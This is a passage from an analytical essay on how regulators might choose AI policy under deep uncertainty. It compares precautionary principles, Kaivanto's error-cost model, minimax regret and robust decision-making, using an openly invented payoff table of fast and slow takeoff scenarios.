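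The burden-shifting version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to show that it is safe. Its best-known text is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and doesn't mention cost. Drug companies already work under a similar rule, since they can't sell a new medicine until trials show it is safe enough. Under such a rule for AI, a frontier developer would have to submit evidence of safety before releasing a model, or even before training it, and inconclusive evidence would count against the company.

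How much the precautionary principle demands of an AI developer depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that the developer must prove safety with absolute certainty. A regulator could set a lower bar, such as requiring that an independent team with full access to the model fail to get useful help with a bioweapon.

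The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about risks, because a company whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise has a reason not to look for dangers. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden, so that people who want to regulate must offer some evidence of serious harm and companies must supply information about their products. This would suit AI well because the companies hold most of the evidence.

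Under the strong version, activities that might cause a catastrophe must stop. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, argued for a version of this before a US Senate committee in 2002, saying that risky activities should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. As Kaivanto notes, this literally requires 100% certainty, more than a criminal court does. A developer would have to stop training any model that might contribute to a catastrophe. The developer could never get permission to restart by testing the model, because a test can show that a model did nothing dangerous during the test but not that it never will. This is stricter than the table's Restriction policy, which licenses some developers.

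### Turning the slogan into a rule

To apply the principle, an official has to decide which harm triggers it, how much evidence to require, and what remedy to use. In the economist Alan Randall's general form, if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, the official should use a remedy more potent than R. For AI, the rule might be that if independent tests show that a model substantially helps a novice make a pandemic virus, its developer may not release the weights and must screen its users.

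Defining the harm is difficult. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that this duty depends on one definition and that the duty's scope is legally uncertain.

The philosopher David Resnik judges the evidence for a threat by whether it makes the threat plausible, rather than probable. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a coherent mechanism or a close precedent, even if we think it will almost certainly not happen. Regulators can also build in a margin for what they don't know. Toxicologists often set the limit for people at a hundredth of the dose that seems acceptable in animals. An AI regulator could similarly treat a model as dangerous once its test scores come within some margin of the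 dangerous level, and narrow the margin as the tests improve.

Randall wants remedies that produce evidence as well as protection. The more people are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence he would require before using it. This favours a staged release with close monitoring over a ban, because people learn little about how a model behaves in use while it is banned.

Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies maximin only in cases that meet Rawls's three conditions and a fourth, that the threats are realistic. He compares it to buying insurance. He thinks people who argue about climate change mostly accept the rule but disagree about whether its conditions hold. With AI, a fast takeoff and the abuse of licensing powers both seem realistic enough to meet the fourth condition.

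Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost every decision rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases are little help in deciding what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner has found what the clear cases have in common, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. Steel's objection matters more for AI because the disputed precautions require large sacrifices and none is sure to work.

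### Risks on every side

The best-known objection to the strong version, which Sunstein (2002) makes in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that it rules out every course of action, including its own remedies and doing nothing. A regulation can cause harm by blocking a benefit, as when slow approval keeps a good medicine from patients. It can also replace one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal.

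The cost of a regulation can lead to deaths, because poorer societies tend to be less healthy. The US government once considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost more than $200 million a year. The limit might have saved anywhere from six to over 100 lives a year. One disputed estimate is that every $7 million in regulatory costs leads to one death, so the limit might also have caused almost 30 deaths a year. An official who had to avoid every possible risk of death could neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

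AI has the same problem. Releasing an open-weight model might help somebody make a bioweapon. Banning the release might deprive defenders of tools they need to stop one, and the agency that enforces the ban might abuse its powers. The philosopher Martin Peterson has studied a formal version of the precautionary principle. It excludes any policy with some chance of a result below a fixed limit. If the limit is −200 and all three futures in the payoff table are possible, this rule excludes Resilience, Hedge and Restriction, because their worst scores are −500, −250 and −600.

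Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time, usually one that is unfamiliar or comes easily to mind. Somebody who worries about superintelligence sees releasing a model as the risk and requiring a licence as the precaution, while somebody who worries about state surveillance sees it the other way round.

Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible and has since proposed narrower versions for irreversible and catastrophic harm. For irreversible harm, he thinks governments should pay something extra to wait and keep their options open. For catastrophic harm, he thinks they should take unlikely disasters seriously and buy protection much as people buy insurance, while counting any dangers the protection creates. The version for irreversible harm counts against both open-weight releases and emergency powers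 that might become permanent.

### Whether Steel's consistency requirement removes the paralysis

Steel, a philosopher of science, finds most replies to the paralysis objection inadequate. One reply is to ignore any threat that lacks a minimum of evidence, but the harms of a precaution may also meet that minimum. Another is that precaution is always relative to a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel answers that there is no good reason to leave resistant bacteria out of the decision. A third reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but this doesn't help regulators, because regulation is also a government action.

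His own answer is to make precautions proportionate, which he defines by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find a suitable version, an official first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. She then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't also rule out the precaution it recommends.

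In the payoff table, a policy passes if it avoids harm in the ordinary slow takeoff and in every other future for which there is enough evidence. The policy with the smallest downside is the one that gives up the fewest points in the ordinary slow takeoff.

| Scores that count as harm | Futures with enough evidence | Policies that pass | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −300 | Fast takeoff | Hedge, Restriction | Hedge |
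| Below −300 | Fast takeoff, failed control | Hedge | Hedge |
| Below −200 | Fast takeoff | Restriction | Restriction |
| Below −200 | Fast takeoff, failed control | None | None |
| Below −200 | Failed control | Resilience, Hedge | Resilience |

With a limit of −300, the method works well. It selects Hedge whether or not failed control is on the list, while plain maximin switches from Restriction to Hedge when failed control is added. With a limit of −200 and good evidence for both dangers, no policy passes. The official then has to raise the standard of evidence until one danger drops out. She ends up with Restriction if the evidence for a fast takeoff is stronger, and Resilience if the evidence for failed control is stronger.

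Requiring consistency therefore meets the objection that the principle contradicts itself, because an official may not use a version that forbids its own remedy. But it doesn't determine where she should set the safety target, and moving the limit from −300 to −200 can change the choice from Hedge to Restriction. Someone who already knows which policy she wants could pick the target to match. Improvements that fall short of the target also count for nothing under this method. When the limit is −200, Hedge fails in a fast takeoff just as Resilience does, although Hedge halves the loss.

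Making the principle precise can create other problems. Peterson proved that some precise versions conflict with other criteria for good decisions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends those results to deep uncertainty, where the principle's defenders had hoped they would not apply.

### Cost-benefit analysis with a written case

Phillips-Robins wants American agencies to use cost-benefit analysis instead. He argues that any threshold of plausibility reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable while a 0.001% chance of a new virus escaping from a laboratory is not, and he sees no way to set such limits without numbers. An agency that has those numbers might as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

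He also thinks the principle gives officials too little guidance. No policy can rule out a pandemic, so an official who wants to eliminate the worst case has nothing to choose. If she only has to take some precautions, the principle amounts to little more than "Do something!", without specifying which precautions to take or how much to spend on them. As a practical matter, he adds, cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in American government that trying to replace it would probably fail.

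Phillips-Robins doesn't trust cost-benefit estimates alone when they depend on tiny probabilities or fat tails. He would amend Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how agencies should analyse new rules, to require agencies to explain their case in words as well. An agency that wanted to license frontier models would estimate the costs and benefits, then explain how a catastrophe might happen and why a licence would make it less likely. He expects this requirement to make officials think harder, consult outside experts and expose their reasoning to Congress and the public.

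His point about thresholds is a good reply to anyone who claims that the principle avoids probabilities altogether. It is weaker against Steel, whose method only requires judging whether one danger has better evidence than another, and people can often do that without agreeing on a number. Cost-benefit analysis also needs a reliable value for the benefits a country forgoes by limiting AI, which nobody has. Still, Phillips-Robins's proposal and the weak version are similar in practice, because under both an agency may act before the science is settled but should consider the drawbacks of acting.

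### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Kaivanto offers a way to decide when precaution shouldn't wait. A regulator can make two mistakes about a new technology. She can block it when it is harmless, or allow it when it is harmful. His model compares the expected costs of these mistakes:

ratio = (chance it is harmless × cost of blocking it needlessly) / (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

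Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, and treat AI as harmful if takeoff would be fast. Moving from Resilience to Hedge costs 20 points if takeoff is slow and saves 250 if it is fast, so the ratio is

(0.7 × 20) / (0.3 × 250) ≈ 0.187.

For moving from Resilience to Restriction, it is

(0.7 × 200) / (0.3 × 350) ≈ 1.33.

Next, the regulator asks how much she could learn from a scientific study. Each study produces a danger score for the technology. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the study is no better than a coin toss, and at d′ = 2 it is quite reliable.

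She then needs a cutoff above which she will intervene. If scores follow a bell curve and count from the harmless average, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

ln(ratio)/d′ + d′/2.

With a poor study (d′ = 0.2), Hedge's cutoff is about −8.3. Practically no technology would score below that, so the study couldn't change the decision and there is no point in waiting for it. With a better study (d′ = 1), the cutoff is about −1.2. A harmless technology would score below that about 12% of the time, so the result might well change the decision.

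Kaivanto describes the possible answers as traffic lights. Red means taking the precaution now, green means letting the technology go ahead, and amber means waiting and monitoring. Suppose the regulator shows red if a harmless technology would score below the cutoff at most 1% of the time, and green if a harmful one would score above it at most 1% of the time. The lights then change at these ratios:

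| Quality of the study (d′) | Red below | Green above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |

When d′ is 0, there is no amber light and the test is the same as break-even analysis. When d′ is 0.2, Hedge gets a red light and Restriction an amber one, so the government should adopt Hedge now and keep studying whether it needs Restriction. When d′ is 1, both get an amber light. Poor science therefore strengthens the case for deciding now, though people who ask for more research usually argue the opposite. If more than one precaution gets a red light, Kaivanto would have the government choose the one with the highest net benefit.

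This approach also deals with the paralysis objection, because a precaution's own dangers raise the ratio without vetoing the precaution. Suppose the chance that officials abuse their licensing powers takes another 50 points off Restriction's expected score, whether takeoff is slow or fast. Its ratio rises to

(0.7 × 250) / (0.3 × 300) ≈ 1.94,

and at d′ = 0.2 the amber light turns green.

The strong version assigns an infinite loss to wrongly allowing a harmful technology, so the ratio is zero and the light is always red. Some opponents of precaution make the reverse assumption and defend an *innovation principle*, which in its strongest form never lets speculative harms hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require the government to count the losses from both mistakes. He also expects people who have stopped trusting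 scientists to split into two camps, because for them d′ is zero and there is no amber light on which they could agree.

Kaivanto acknowledges a serious limitation of the model. General-purpose AI has so many possible uses, including malicious ones, that nobody can list the consequences of each mistake. For the same reason, he doubts that *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, can handle general-purpose models, though he thinks they suit specific applications. The calculations above are possible only because the scores in the payoff table are invented. Even where the consequences can be listed, opposing interest groups will dispute them. Kaivanto presents the model mainly as a structure for reasoning about regulation, and it can offer no more than that for frontier AI.

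### The principle in AI law

The precautionary principle has been part of European Union law since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes the AI Act's approach to this principle. The Act sorts applications by risk and requires the high-risk ones to pass tests before they go on sale. Kaivanto reports that the innovation principle guided the drafting of the same Act, which requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The two accounts are compatible, since a law can impose checks on some products and make it easier to experiment with others.

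According to AEI, this kind of risk management was designed for older AI systems that analyse large datasets and is poorly suited to language models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) adds that it cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses to general rules for AI.

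That advice is reasonable for AI in hiring or medicine, where people can correct a mistake after discovering it. It doesn't help much with a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. Rules for specific uses would also miss dangers that arise inside an AI company before the model has any customers, which is where AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff to begin.

The most explicit use of the principle in AI legislation is a bill in the Hawaii legislature, quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, that would make innovators show that their AI does no harm. It would also require regulation of anything that might seriously endanger people or nature, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". The wording is almost identical to the definition that Sunstein wrote in 2002 to argue that the principle is paralysing. Taken literally, the bill would also require the state to regulate its own AI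 regulators, because their decisions could endanger health by delaying a useful medical system.

R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* reports Adam Thierer's view that bills like Hawaii's threaten to derail AI. He criticizes SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, most harshly because it would have created a powerful new regulator and exposed developers to criminal penalties for what their users did. Those are objections to the remedy, and a legislature could meet them by changing the penalties. The Hawaii bill has a more basic fault, because speculative evidence is enough to trigger it and almost any new technology would meet that standard.

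## Minimax regret: limiting the cost of having chosen wrongly

Under maximin, a bad outcome counts against a policy even if every alternative would have turned out as badly or worse. For example, restriction scores −150 in a fast takeoff, but no other policy in the payoff table scores higher there. *Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one available in the same future. *Regret* is the gap between their scores, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

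Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, while reviewing a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Dominitz and Manski recount that Wald had studied maximin, which Savage thought too pessimistic because it considers only the worst cases.

### The regret table

The best available score is 100 in a slow takeoff and −150 in a fast one. A policy's regret in each column is the best score in that column minus the policy's own score.

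| Policy | Regret if takeoff is slow | Regret if takeoff is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Hedge | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Restriction | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Hedge wins. A government that chooses it will end up at most 100 points behind the best policy on the list.

Minimax regret also selects Hedge if the list includes the slow takeoff in which central control fails or is abused, where the regrets are 0 for Resilience, 30 for Hedge and 680 for Restriction. It still selects Hedge if the government might abuse its powers in a fast takeoff, where Hedge's regret is again 100. Maximin picked a different policy for each of these three lists. Adding a column for extinction, with −1,000 for every policy, wouldn't change the choice, because every regret in that column would be zero. But, as under maximin, a licensing law would get no credit for making extinction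 less likely.

The choice is more sensitive to the size of the losses. If all three losses in a fast takeoff were twice as large, Hedge's largest regret would be 200, tying it with Restriction, and if they were any larger, Restriction would win. With failed control included, the losses would have to be nearly seven times as large before Hedge lost its advantage.

### How evidence can change the choice

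Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates his complaint about maximin with a man about to use a ladder that may be dangerously defective. If he buys a new one, he loses 1 point whatever state the old one is in. Using the old one gains him 1 point if it is sound and loses him 10 if it isn't. Savage found it absurd that, under maximin, the man should replace the old ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound.

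Maximin makes imperfect evidence about takeoff useless in the same way. Suppose a study of takeoff speed has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether takeoff will be slow or fast. The government could choose Resilience if the study predicts a slow takeoff and Restriction if it predicts a fast one. In a fast takeoff, it would then average

0.9 × (−150) + 0.1 × (−500) = −185.

That is worse than the −150 it would get by always choosing Restriction, so under maximin the government ignores the study. Under minimax regret, following the study has an average regret of 0.1 × 200 = 20 if takeoff is slow and 0.1 × 350 = 35 if it is fast. Both are far below Hedge's 100, so the government should follow the study, as long as the study is wrong less than about 29% of the time.

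### Why the rule favours intermediate policies

A policy designed for one takeoff speed tends to have no regret at that speed and high regret at the other. Suppose Hedge were unavailable, but the government could blend Resilience and Restriction and receive the weighted average of their scores. If r is the share of Restriction, the regret is 200r in a slow takeoff and 350(1 − r) in a fast one. These are equal when r is about 64%, which makes the largest regret about 127, compared with 200 for pure Restriction and 350 for pure Resilience.

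This happens with any two policies if each is better in some future. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result. If one policy's largest regret is A and the other's is B, the best blend has a largest regret of

AB/(A + B),

which is always smaller than both A and B. The rule would therefore recommend a compromise between almost any two positions, however foolish one of them was, so its recommendation is no evidence that the compromise is right.

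Blends may also score worse than their parts suggest, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If a half-and-half policy scored −50 in a slow takeoff and −450 in a fast one, its largest regret would be 300, and Restriction would beat it. Hedge does well in the table because its scores give it a largest regret of 100, which is lower than that of any blend of the other two policies.

### Manski's case for diversifying

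The economist Charles Manski is the rule's main advocate in public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal", meaning it does nearly as well in every possible future as the best policy for that future. He recommends the rule for planners who have no credible probabilities.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) uses the example of an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it kills anyone who doesn't get the right treatment. Either treatment A or treatment B works, but nobody knows which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

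If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. Suppose it gives B to a share d of the population and A to the rest. Its regret is the share that dies needlessly, which is d if A works and 1 − d if B works. Its maximum regret is smallest when d is 50%, so half the population survives whichever treatment works. An agency that maximised the expected number of survivors would instead give everyone the treatment that seemed more likely to work, even if the difference was slight. Manski thinks either choice could reasonably be defended.

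Maximin also recommends an even split here, because the best achievable result is the same whichever treatment works. To see how the rules differ, suppose that B, if it is the one that works, saves only 60% of the people who take it. Minimax regret then requires

d = 0.6(1 − d), so d = 37.5%,

while maximin requires

1 − d = 0.6d, so d = 62.5%.

Under maximin, most people get the weaker treatment, so that the same number survive either way. Minimax regret favors giving most people A, the stronger treatment, because withholding A when it works would lead to more deaths than the opposite mistake.

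If people fall ill in waves, the agency can also learn from the first wave and treat later patients better. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, therefore recommends trying a new policy on part of the population, unless the fixed costs are large or there are moral objections to treating people differently. This could work for AI in schools or hospitals, but not for open-weight release, because once a developer releases a model to some people, everyone can get it.

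Researchers have developed the rule furthest in climate policy. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied it to a planner who knows neither which climate model is right nor how much to discount the future. Their results pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2% a year. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret, using 100 model structures drawn from published research.

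Even with so many models, analysts must decide what to leave out. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) notes that the 2022 analysis was manageable partly because it omitted some important uncertainties, and that the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming are also uncertain. AI policy has no comparable collection of models for calculating regrets.

The rule's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem when a planner learns from data. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), it covers a procedure's average performance across possible samples, not the recommendation she gets from her actual sample. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that two procedures can both be optimal under the rule and still recommend different policies from the same data.

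### How a policy nobody chooses can change the result

The best-known defect of minimax regret is that adding an unattractive policy can change which of the other policies the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a full halt to advanced AI development, which scores −400 in a slow takeoff and 0 in a fast one.

| Policy | Regret if takeoff is slow | Regret if takeoff is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
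| Resilience | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Hedge | 20 | 250 | 250 |
| Restriction | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Halt | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Adding the halt moves the choice from Hedge to Restriction, even though the halt itself isn't chosen. Hedge is still 180 points better than Restriction in a slow takeoff and 100 points worse in a fast one. But the halt raises the best score in a fast takeoff from −150 to 0, which adds 150 points to every other policy's regret there. This increases Hedge's largest regret, which was already in the fast takeoff, but not Restriction's, which is in the slow one. Under expected value or maximin, adding a policy can't reverse the order of two others.

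Savage credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He agrees that the switch would be absurd if minimax regret were meant to find the best option, but he regards it as only a rule of thumb. He finds the switch more natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentioned goose.

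Legislatures behave like that too, which gives campaigners a reason to propose extreme policies. Someone who wants a licensing regime could propose a halt to make licensing look moderate. The defect matters a great deal for AI because people disagree about which policies are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce strict limits. If a halt were evaded so widely that it scored below −50 in a fast takeoff, Hedge would still win. People who disagree about whether to include a halt are therefore partly disagreeing about how well it would work.

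An official can guard against menu-rigging by requiring each policy's sponsor to explain who would enact and enforce it, and by scoring each policy on how it would probably work in practice. She should also publish the result with and without each disputed policy. If the winner changes, her recommendation depends on a judgement about feasibility, which she should defend openly.

She could also compare the policies two at a time, so that a third can't affect the result. Hedge beats each of the other three this way. But when there are two futures and each policy in a pair is better in one of them, this method picks the same policy as maximizing expected value with a 50% chance of each future, so an official who used it to avoid probabilities would have assumed equal ones without noticing. With three or more futures, the comparisons can also go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C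 beating A.

### The Bayesian objection and disagreement among advisers

*Bayesians*, who assign a probability to every uncertain event and maximise expected value, can point out that once the halt is an option, Restriction has the highest expected value only if the chance of a fast takeoff is between 64.3% and 66.7%. Hedge is better below that range, and the halt is better above it. A government that chooses Restriction because of minimax regret is acting as if the probability lay in that range, without any evidence that it does.

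Savage gave an example in which the rule makes no use of what people know. In the early 1950s he imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though he expected his readers to agree that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment. In the same way, if good evidence put the chance of a fast takeoff below 5%, minimax regret would still recommend Hedge, although Resilience would have the higher expected value. By 1972 Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

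This objection is strong when people have useful evidence about the probabilities. Manski's case for the rule applies when they don't, and the evidence on takeoff speed falls somewhere in between. Savage also describes a version of the rule that better suits this middle case, for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates how far each policy falls short of the one she considers best. The group then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall across all members is smallest.

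Take the ten advisers from the discussion of maximin, nine of whom put the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% and one at 90%. The largest shortfalls are:

- **Resilience:** 295 points, according to the worried adviser
- **Hedge:** 72 points, according to the worried adviser
- **Restriction:** 189 points, according to the other nine

Hedge wins, whereas judging policies by their worst average over the same range favoured Restriction. Savage calls the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the result would be the same if nine advisers were worried and one was not. He also warns that members might lie about their probabilities to influence the result. Lying wouldn't help the worried adviser here, because even if she claimed to be certain of a fast takeoff, Hedge's shortfall would rise only to 100, well below Restriction's 189.

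Savage thinks people might reasonably accept either version when the largest loss is small, because they can then tell a critic that they have little to lose. Hedge only partly meets that condition. Its largest regret, 100, is well below its rivals' but as large as all the gains from a few decades of AI.

### Regret and blame

Savage preferred to call the gap "loss", because "regret" sounds emotional and suggests that people will find out how much better they could have done. A government that chooses Restriction before a slow takeoff has a regret of 200, but nobody can point to the medicines that researchers would otherwise have discovered, so the officials responsible may never face much criticism. If they choose Resilience and takeoff is fast, any survivors will see the harm and blame them for it.

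People may also blame an official whose regret is zero. Restriction is the best available policy in a fast takeoff, but society still ends up at −150, and the public may blame her for all of it. Critics may compare her choice with a policy nobody had thought of at the time. An official who wanted to limit her own blame would therefore give too little weight to benefits that never appear, and might choose Restriction where minimax regret favours Hedge.

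### Regret arguments about AI policy

Few published papers, if any, apply minimax regret to AI policy. Dominitz and Manski explain the rule in their article on superintelligence, but they ask whether machines will handle missing data better than people. In AI research, the term can also refer to a way of training AI agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "policy" to mean an agent's way of behaving. An adversary chooses the game levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, and training aims to minimize that shortfall.

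Informal arguments based on regret are easier to find. LawAI's introduction to Winter and Bullock's essay contrasts the benefits that overregulation could forfeit with the disasters that could follow from too little regulation. The lost benefits correspond to the regret from choosing Restriction in a slow takeoff, and the disasters to the regret from choosing Resilience in a fast one. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence may come soon but considers most proposals for governing it premature. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview, Ball favours "robust" interventions "we're unlikely to regret".

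The claim that over-preparing is a smaller mistake than under-preparing also compares two regrets, although people can read it as a claim about expected value. Hedge loses 20 points if takeoff is slow, while Resilience loses 350 if it is fast. The claim is also true of Restriction, which loses 200 points if takeoff is slow, still less than 350. If Resilience and Restriction were the only policies, minimax regret would select Restriction. As with expected value, a burdensome measure can therefore look justified because the list omits a less burdensome one.

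Minimax regret is also a poor way to argue for keeping the losses from preparation small. If Hedge lost as little as Winter and Bullock expect, the break-even probability would fall, but Hedge's largest regret would stay at 100 because it comes from the fast takeoff. It would still be 100 if Hedge lost 99 points in a slow takeoff.

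## Robust decision-making: testing policies across many futures

Minimax regret ranks each policy only by its largest regret and ignores how it performs in other futures. *Robust decision-making* (RDM) takes those other futures into account. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify where it fails, and try to fix it. They are looking for a *robust policy*, one that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

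Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making (RDM) around 2000, after a long argument about war games. In April 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics of combat simulation at RAND challenged its proponents to predict how the war would go. The proponents declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. RDM is one answer, because a model may help identify the futures in which a plan would fail even if it can't predict which future will occur.

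### How the method works

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts normally agree on a forecast and then recommend the best policy for it. If people dispute the forecast, they argue about it instead of the policy, and if they accept it, they may choose a policy that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong. With RDM, they start from a proposed policy and look for the assumptions that would make it fail:

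1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties that matter, and a model that connects them. They don't have to agree on any probabilities.
2. Analysts run each policy through the model under many combinations of assumptions and store the results.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
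5. They show the decision-makers what each version gains and gives up. The decision-makers then choose one or go back and redefine the problem.

*Exploratory modelling* means running a model under many sets of assumptions without treating any of them as the forecast. *Scenario discovery* means searching for the conditions that separate a policy's failures from its successes. One common algorithm starts with the full range of every uncertain input and repeatedly trims off a slice in which the policy seldom fails. This leaves a smaller region where failures are common, which analysts can describe in a sentence. A simpler description is easier to use but misclassifies more runs.

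The revised policy is often *adaptive*. It consists of steps to take now, indicators to watch, and prepared changes to make if the indicators cross a threshold.

### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency is a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases running to 2030, which varied six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and coping with shortages cost at least 20% more than its best estimate.

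Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Using scenario discovery, they traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these occurred, the plan did reasonably well.

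The analysts then tested revisions. One kept the same first steps but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand, with further action if the gap grew too wide. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years cut them to 25. The agency chose this version over a larger package that would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. According to RAND, describing its own work, even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan.

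Most of the improvement came from the five-yearly reviews. Five years between reviews suits a water supply, where shortages build up over years, but a fast takeoff could begin and end in that time. An adaptive AI policy therefore needs indicators that change early in a takeoff, but the companies and governments with the best evidence may want to keep it secret.

RDM can also expose an assumption that decides the result. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and eventually approved, renewing a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected renewal to cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in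 losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Renewing the law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

Models of AI policy would need a similar assumption about what governments do in a crisis. If an analyst assumes that a country with a resilience-first policy would never impose emergency controls, or would always impose them in time, that assumption already determines much of the result.

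### Hedge against Resilience in nine cases

The payoff table assumes that Hedge halves the 500-point loss from a fast takeoff, but nobody knows how well it would work. Suppose an official considers three probabilities of a fast takeoff (1%, 10% and 30%) and three possible levels of effectiveness, in which Hedge averts 10%, 50% or 90% of the loss. Hedge still costs 20 points if takeoff is slow. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff and h is the share of the loss that Hedge averts, its expected advantage over Resilience is

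500hp − 20(1 − p).

| Chance of fast takeoff | Hedge averts 10% | Hedge averts 50% | Hedge averts 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | −19.3 | −17.3 | −15.3 |
| 10% | −13 | 7 | 27 |
| 30% | 1 | 61 | 121 |

Hedge wins in five of the nine cells: two of the three with a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, and all three with a 30% chance. At 1%, Hedge would lose even if it averted the whole loss. To win at 10%, it has to avert at least 36% of the loss, and at 30% only about 9%.

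This shows the official which evidence to look for. If she thinks the chance is about 10%, she should find out whether Hedge would work, perhaps by running an exercise in which the new staff respond to a simulated emergency. If she is sure the chance is 1%, the exercise can't change her choice. She can also try to make Hedge cheaper. If it cost only 2 points, which Winter and Bullock might consider realistic, it would win in eight of the nine cells. Hedge's one-point win in the bottom-left cell is fragile, because it would lose there if it cost 22 points.

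The table doesn't show how much weight each cell deserves. The number of cells Hedge wins depends on which values the official chose to test, so winning five of nine doesn't give it a 56% chance of being the better policy. Hedge would have won eight cells if she had used 10%, 30% and 60%, and none if she had used 1%, 2% and 3%.

She can still ask what she would have to believe to choose Resilience, the kind of question Lempert and colleagues recommend. Suppose she thinks Hedge averts half the loss and finds the 10% and 30% estimates equally credible. Resilience is then the better choice only if she puts more than about 66% of the weight on the 1% estimate.

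When only two inputs are uncertain, robust decision-making adds little to break-even analysis, which can be done by hand. It is worth the extra work when many inputs interact and people can't see in advance which combination is dangerous, as in the water study.

### Whether probabilities return through the back door

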